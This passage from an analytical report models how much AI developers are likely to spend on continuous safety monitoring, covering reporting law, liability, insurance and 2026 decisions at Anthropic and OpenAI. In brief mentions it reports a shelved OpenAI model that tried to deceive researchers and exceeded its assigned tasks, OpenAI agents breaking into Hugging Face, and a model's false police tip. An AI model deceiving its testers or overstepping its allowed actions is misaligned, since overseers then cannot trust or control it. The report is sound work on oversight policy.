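| EU duties for the most capable models | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes, once they apply | Yes, but much of it by deployers |
| EU product liability | Yes | Yes, while the developer controls the system |
| Incident reporting | No | Response, but not detection |
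| Regular audits (Illinois, House draft) | Yes | Yes, if auditors examine live systems |
| Power to block models (Senate draft) | Yes | Only if it continues after release |
| Limited release plus approval | Yes | During the trial |

Incident reporting rules raise spending on response, because a developer needs staff who can investigate an incident and write a report within 72 hours. They affect monitoring less than one might expect, because developers can't report incidents they don't discover. The deadline may even give developers a small incentive to monitor less.

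The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a developer could delay its report by delaying the investigation that would confirm one. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which removes most of the benefit of a slow investigation. New York's rule doesn't help if the developer never collected the facts, as when Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip.

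The EU's duties for the most capable models are probably the policy that currently matters most for forecasting spending on continuous monitoring, because they apply after release and carry fines large enough to affect budgets. Regular audits could matter as much if auditors tested live systems, but the scope of these audits is still unsettled, and Illinois won't require them until 2028.

### Reporting rules that don't punish looking

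In an earlier example, a developer decided not to search for a fault because finding it would add $35 million in liability. The law can change that decision in several ways.

One option is to reduce the extra liability to less than $30 million, the point below which the search was worthwhile. Similarly, if a company finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of the fine but can still recover any profit the company made from the violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company in a sandbox that follows the agreed plan in good faith pays no fine for breaking the Act, though it remains liable to anyone it harms.

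Alternatively, the law could raise the cost of not searching by adding a penalty whenever a fault causes harm that a reasonable search would have prevented. A penalty above $5 million would make the search worthwhile if every missed fault eventually came to light, but it would have to be above $10 million if only half did. A regulator would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable search, which is easier if developers must already meet a clear standard.

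Courts could also charge the developer the same amount no matter who finds the problem. In the detection model, that would raise the developer's optimal spending on checks from $47 million back to $62 million.

Confidentiality helps, but less than it may seem. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and rivals can't request them, but a victim who sues can still demand the developer's own files. American patient safety law goes further. It keeps the reports that hospitals send to specialised safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but patients can still get the original medical records. A similar rule for AI would let victims prove what happened without giving them the developer's frank analysis of its own mistakes.

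Confidential reports can also reach more regulators without becoming public. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Developers could then submit one report instead of several, which would save them some work, though each extra recipient makes a leak slightly more likely.

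Kesari's results are a reason not to require developers to report everything. Regulators who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious ones, and developers may set their filters to produce fewer alerts. Developers could instead report minor failures in a quarterly summary, and the short deadline could apply only to serious incidents and near misses.

New York's office could also collect the data that forecasters most lack. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows it to consider requiring more information after an incident. If each report recorded when the incident began, when someone noticed it, and whether that person worked for the developer, a few years of reports would give a first estimate of how well monitoring works.

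## Putting the forecast together and testing it

The earlier calculations give alternative estimates of the same invented developer's budget, so a forecaster shouldn't add them up. All amounts are illustrative.

| Estimate | Yearly spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention model (Gordon–Loeb) | $69 million | 0.35% |
| Detection model | $77 million | 0.39% |
| Prevention model, with $300 million of insurance that ignores monitoring | $62 million | 0.31% |
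| Prevention model, with $300 million of insurance priced on monitoring | $71 million | 0.36% |
| Prevention model, with a fine of 3% of revenue after half of incidents | $76 million | 0.38% |
| Present spending, estimated from traffic and staff | $100 million | 0.50% |

The prevention model's estimate of $69 million and the detection model's estimate of $77 million are close only because of the inputs. If checking all traffic cost $400 million a year instead of $100 million, the detection model would give $155 million while the prevention model would still give $69 million, so the detection estimate doesn't confirm the prevention estimate.

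Insurance and the fine can cancel each other out. Insurance with a premium that doesn't depend on monitoring reduces the private loss by $300 million, and the fine adds $300 million on average, so the best budget for a developer with both would again be $69 million. If the premium did depend on monitoring, the best budget would be $78 million.

Present spending is a better guide to next year's budget than the prevention model. The developer will probably spend about $100 million, with a 31% chance that an incident somewhere in the industry raises this to about $134 million, or 0.67% of revenue. The fine probably wouldn't change either figure, because the developer already spends more than the fine would justify. Over several years, the budget should fall gradually towards the $69 million to $78 million that the prevention model supports.

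### How wide the range is

With α = 0.05 per $ million and β = 1, the prevention model gives these budgets for different risks:

| Yearly probability | Private loss | Expected private loss | Best budget | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $25 million | 0.12% |
| 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | $69 million | 0.35% |
| 40% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $180 million | 0.90% |

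The highest expected loss is twenty times the lowest, but the highest budget is only about seven times the lowest, because spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss.

The budget reaches either end of this range only if both inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the three probabilities and the three losses are equally likely and independent, all nine combinations are equally likely, and seven of them give a budget between $43 million and $121 million. The average is $82 million, above the middle value of $69 million, because the high budgets are further from the middle than the low ones.

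The range also assumes that the forecaster knows how effective monitoring is. If α could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.1, the range would widen to between $21 million and $266 million. That is still below $325 million, the top of the estimate for present spending. At α = 0.05, a developer would have to expect private losses of about $6 billion a year to justify spending that much.

### Common errors

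Each of these mistakes leaves a recognisable sign in the forecast.

| Error | Forecast for the invented developer | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Treating 37% of expected loss as a target | $147 million instead of $69 million | The budget is the same share of expected loss however well monitoring works |
| Counting other people's losses as the developer's own | $159 million instead of $69 million | Making the developer pay more damages doesn't change the budget |
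| Counting safety research as monitoring | $2.2 billion, if the developer pledges 20% of its compute to research | The budget stays the same when traffic doubles |
| Assuming smooth responses | $110 million instead of either $100 million or $134 million | The forecast is slightly too high in quiet years and far too low after an incident |
| Ignoring falling unit costs | $150 million instead of $100 million, if traffic doubles and the cost of a check halves | The forecast is too high every year, by a growing amount |

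Forecasters can easily overcorrect for falling unit costs, because a developer may spend part of the savings on more checks. In the detection model, halving the cost of a check would lead the developer to check all its traffic instead of 77%. Its spending would fall from $77 million to $50 million, rather than to the $39 million it would spend if it still checked 77%.

### Whether profit explains what developers do

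The prevention and detection models assume that a developer cares only about its own costs. Three decisions in 2026 offer a rough test of that assumption. None of them set a monitoring budget, so they are better evidence of motives than of how much developers will spend.

**Anthropic's pause commitment.** Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would stop developing a model if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. A week earlier, chief executive Dario Amodei had said the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

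Private costs could explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, so a pause that cost a tenth of a year's revenue would have cost about $4 million when it made the promise and $460 million two years later. But the reason given in the policy is based on Anthropic's mission. According to the passage in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Either profit or safety could have motivated the decision, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

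Dropping the pause may also have changed less than it seemed to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar protections, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A developer has a similar reason to avoid looking for faults when finding them would add to its liability. Dropping the pause could therefore have made honest monitoring cheaper.

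Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it says it had introduced "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" (Anthropic, 2026). Its new goals include keeping central records of its important development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could raise spending even though the pause commitment is gone. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Without such a promise, a forecaster can't use the policy to set a minimum for the budget.

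In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

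Private loss alone could explain this decision. Suppose a similar model would have raised the invented developer's revenue by 5% for two months, until a replacement was ready, and that half of the extra revenue was profit. Shelving the model would cost $83 million. With a private loss of $2 billion per incident, shelving it would be worthwhile if releasing it raised the chance of an incident by more than 4.2 percentage points. That is a large increase for a developer whose yearly risk is 4.5%, but plausible for a model that deceives its testers. OpenAI also had more to lose than usual, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. It had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it still had a new product to sell.

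On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

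Private loss could still explain this, though less easily. Part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights, the learned values a thief would need to copy it, which are among Anthropic's most valuable assets. Investors didn't treat the delay as a loss either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may have caused the rise.

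The delay might also have cost less than it appeared. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that the company was taking other costly steps, including moving researchers to safety work.

Those moves matter more for a monitoring forecast than the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. At the earlier rate of $1.2 million per employee, 100 people cost $120 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but only some of them will work on monitoring. Because these employees were already on the payroll, Anthropic's personnel expenses might not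 increase even if its monitoring budget rose sharply.

### Mission, staff and founders' control

A developer that cares about harm to others will count some of the external loss as its own. If the hypothetical developer valued each dollar of other people's losses at 27 cents, it would act as if an incident cost it $3.6 billion, and its best budget would be $100 million, which equals its estimated present spending. But a developer with no such concern would also spend $100 million if it expected larger private losses than the forecaster assumed, so the forecaster can't infer the motive from the budget alone.

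A developer's response to a change in the law could show how much it counts other people's losses. If courts awarded another $500 million in damages per incident, a developer that ignored those losses would raise its best monitoring budget by about 15%, from $69 million to $80 million. One that already counted them at 27 cents on the dollar would raise its budget by only 6%, from $100 million to $106 million.

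Some monitoring spending that looks like concern for others may be made for business reasons. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, argues that fewer than 100 people are skilled enough to lead research on the most advanced AI, and that many of them won't just join the company that pays most. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. If each dollar spent on monitoring saved the hypothetical developer 25 cents in recruitment and pay, that would work like a 25% subsidy and raise the best budget to $83 million, even for a company interested only in profit.

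Founders' control could matter most when safety and profit conflict. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force a cut in monitoring. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's stock market listing raised $81 billion, so a shortage of money is also unlikely to force a cut soon. A forecaster should expect Anthropic's budget to move towards the private optimum more slowly than the budget of an investor-controlled company.

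Control lets the founders spend more but doesn't require them to. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say this leaves Anthropic wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. A commenter on Nottingham's essay argues that developers need so much capital that they have every incentive to keep investors happy.

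Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by citing costly choices, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic has accepted near-term costs on some occasions but not on others. Amodei also opposes weakening developers' liability for harm, even for those that comply with new AI laws. A company that wanted only to reduce its private loss would probably welcome weaker liability, though it is easy to support liability in an essay.

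Profit therefore remains a reasonable starting assumption, but the range for Anthropic should extend higher than the range for a company that its founders don't control. There is too little evidence to say how much higher.

### What would count against the forecast

A forecaster should decide before the year begins which observations would show that the forecast was wrong. These thresholds are for a developer the size of the invented one. Converting them to percentages of revenue gives rough thresholds for other developers.

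| Observation | Consistent with the forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed monitoring budget | $25 million to $180 million | Below $25 million or above $325 million |
| Traffic given the slow check in an ordinary month | 0.2% to 10% | More than 10% |
| Average time to detect a costly incident | About a week | More than a month |
| Premium discount for raising monitoring from $60 million to $70 million | 8% to 12.5% | More than 14%, or almost nothing from an insurer that inspects monitoring |

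A monitoring budget between $180 million and $325 million would support the estimate based on traffic and staff. It would also suggest that the developer has larger private losses than assumed or cares about more than its own losses. A budget between $25 million and $80 million would fit the prevention model but mean that the estimate based on traffic and staff was too high. A budget below $25 million would contradict both the model and the estimate. If several developers cut their budgets from one year to the next without being short of money, the assumption that budgets rarely fall would be wrong.

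A disclosed figure is useful only if the developer states what it includes. Anthropic could still spread monitoring costs across compute and personnel in its first annual accounts as a listed company, as it did in its earlier accounts.

The share of traffic that gets the slow check had the largest effect on the estimate of present spending, so a developer that disclosed this share would help test the forecast even if it kept its budget secret. A high share during a launch wouldn't count against the forecast, because developers check new products more heavily.

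For incidents that cost $3 million a day, the detection model gives an average of 6.5 days to discovery. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, only about 1% of incidents would last more than 30 days. With four incidents a year, the chance of at least one lasting that long would be roughly 4%. Two such incidents in a year would be strong evidence that the developer checks less than is optimal under the model, or that its checks are worse than assumed.

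A developer's stopping time is a different measure because it starts when someone gives the order to stop, which could be weeks after the problem began. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

Outside assessors may provide better figures. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. If the assessors report how many planted attacks the monitors caught, and how quickly, a forecaster could replace some of the invented inputs with measurements.

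With α = 0.05, raising monitoring spending from $60 million to $70 million should reduce a risk-based insurance premium by 11%. With β = 1, no value of α can produce a discount above about 14%, so a larger one would mean that the curve is wrong or that the insurer is discounting to win business. A 2% discount would imply that monitoring is too ineffective for the invented developer to buy any, unless the insurer never inspects its clients' monitoring and so isn't pricing this part of the risk.

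One year of results from eight developers will tell us less than eight independent tests of the forecast would. If an incident at one developer leads all eight to spend more, the eight increases count as a single test. A year without any increase would also be weak evidence, since the forecast gives that outcome a 69% chance. Three serious incidents at different developers in one year would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of three or more is about 0.4% if each developer's risk is 4.5% and the incidents are independent.
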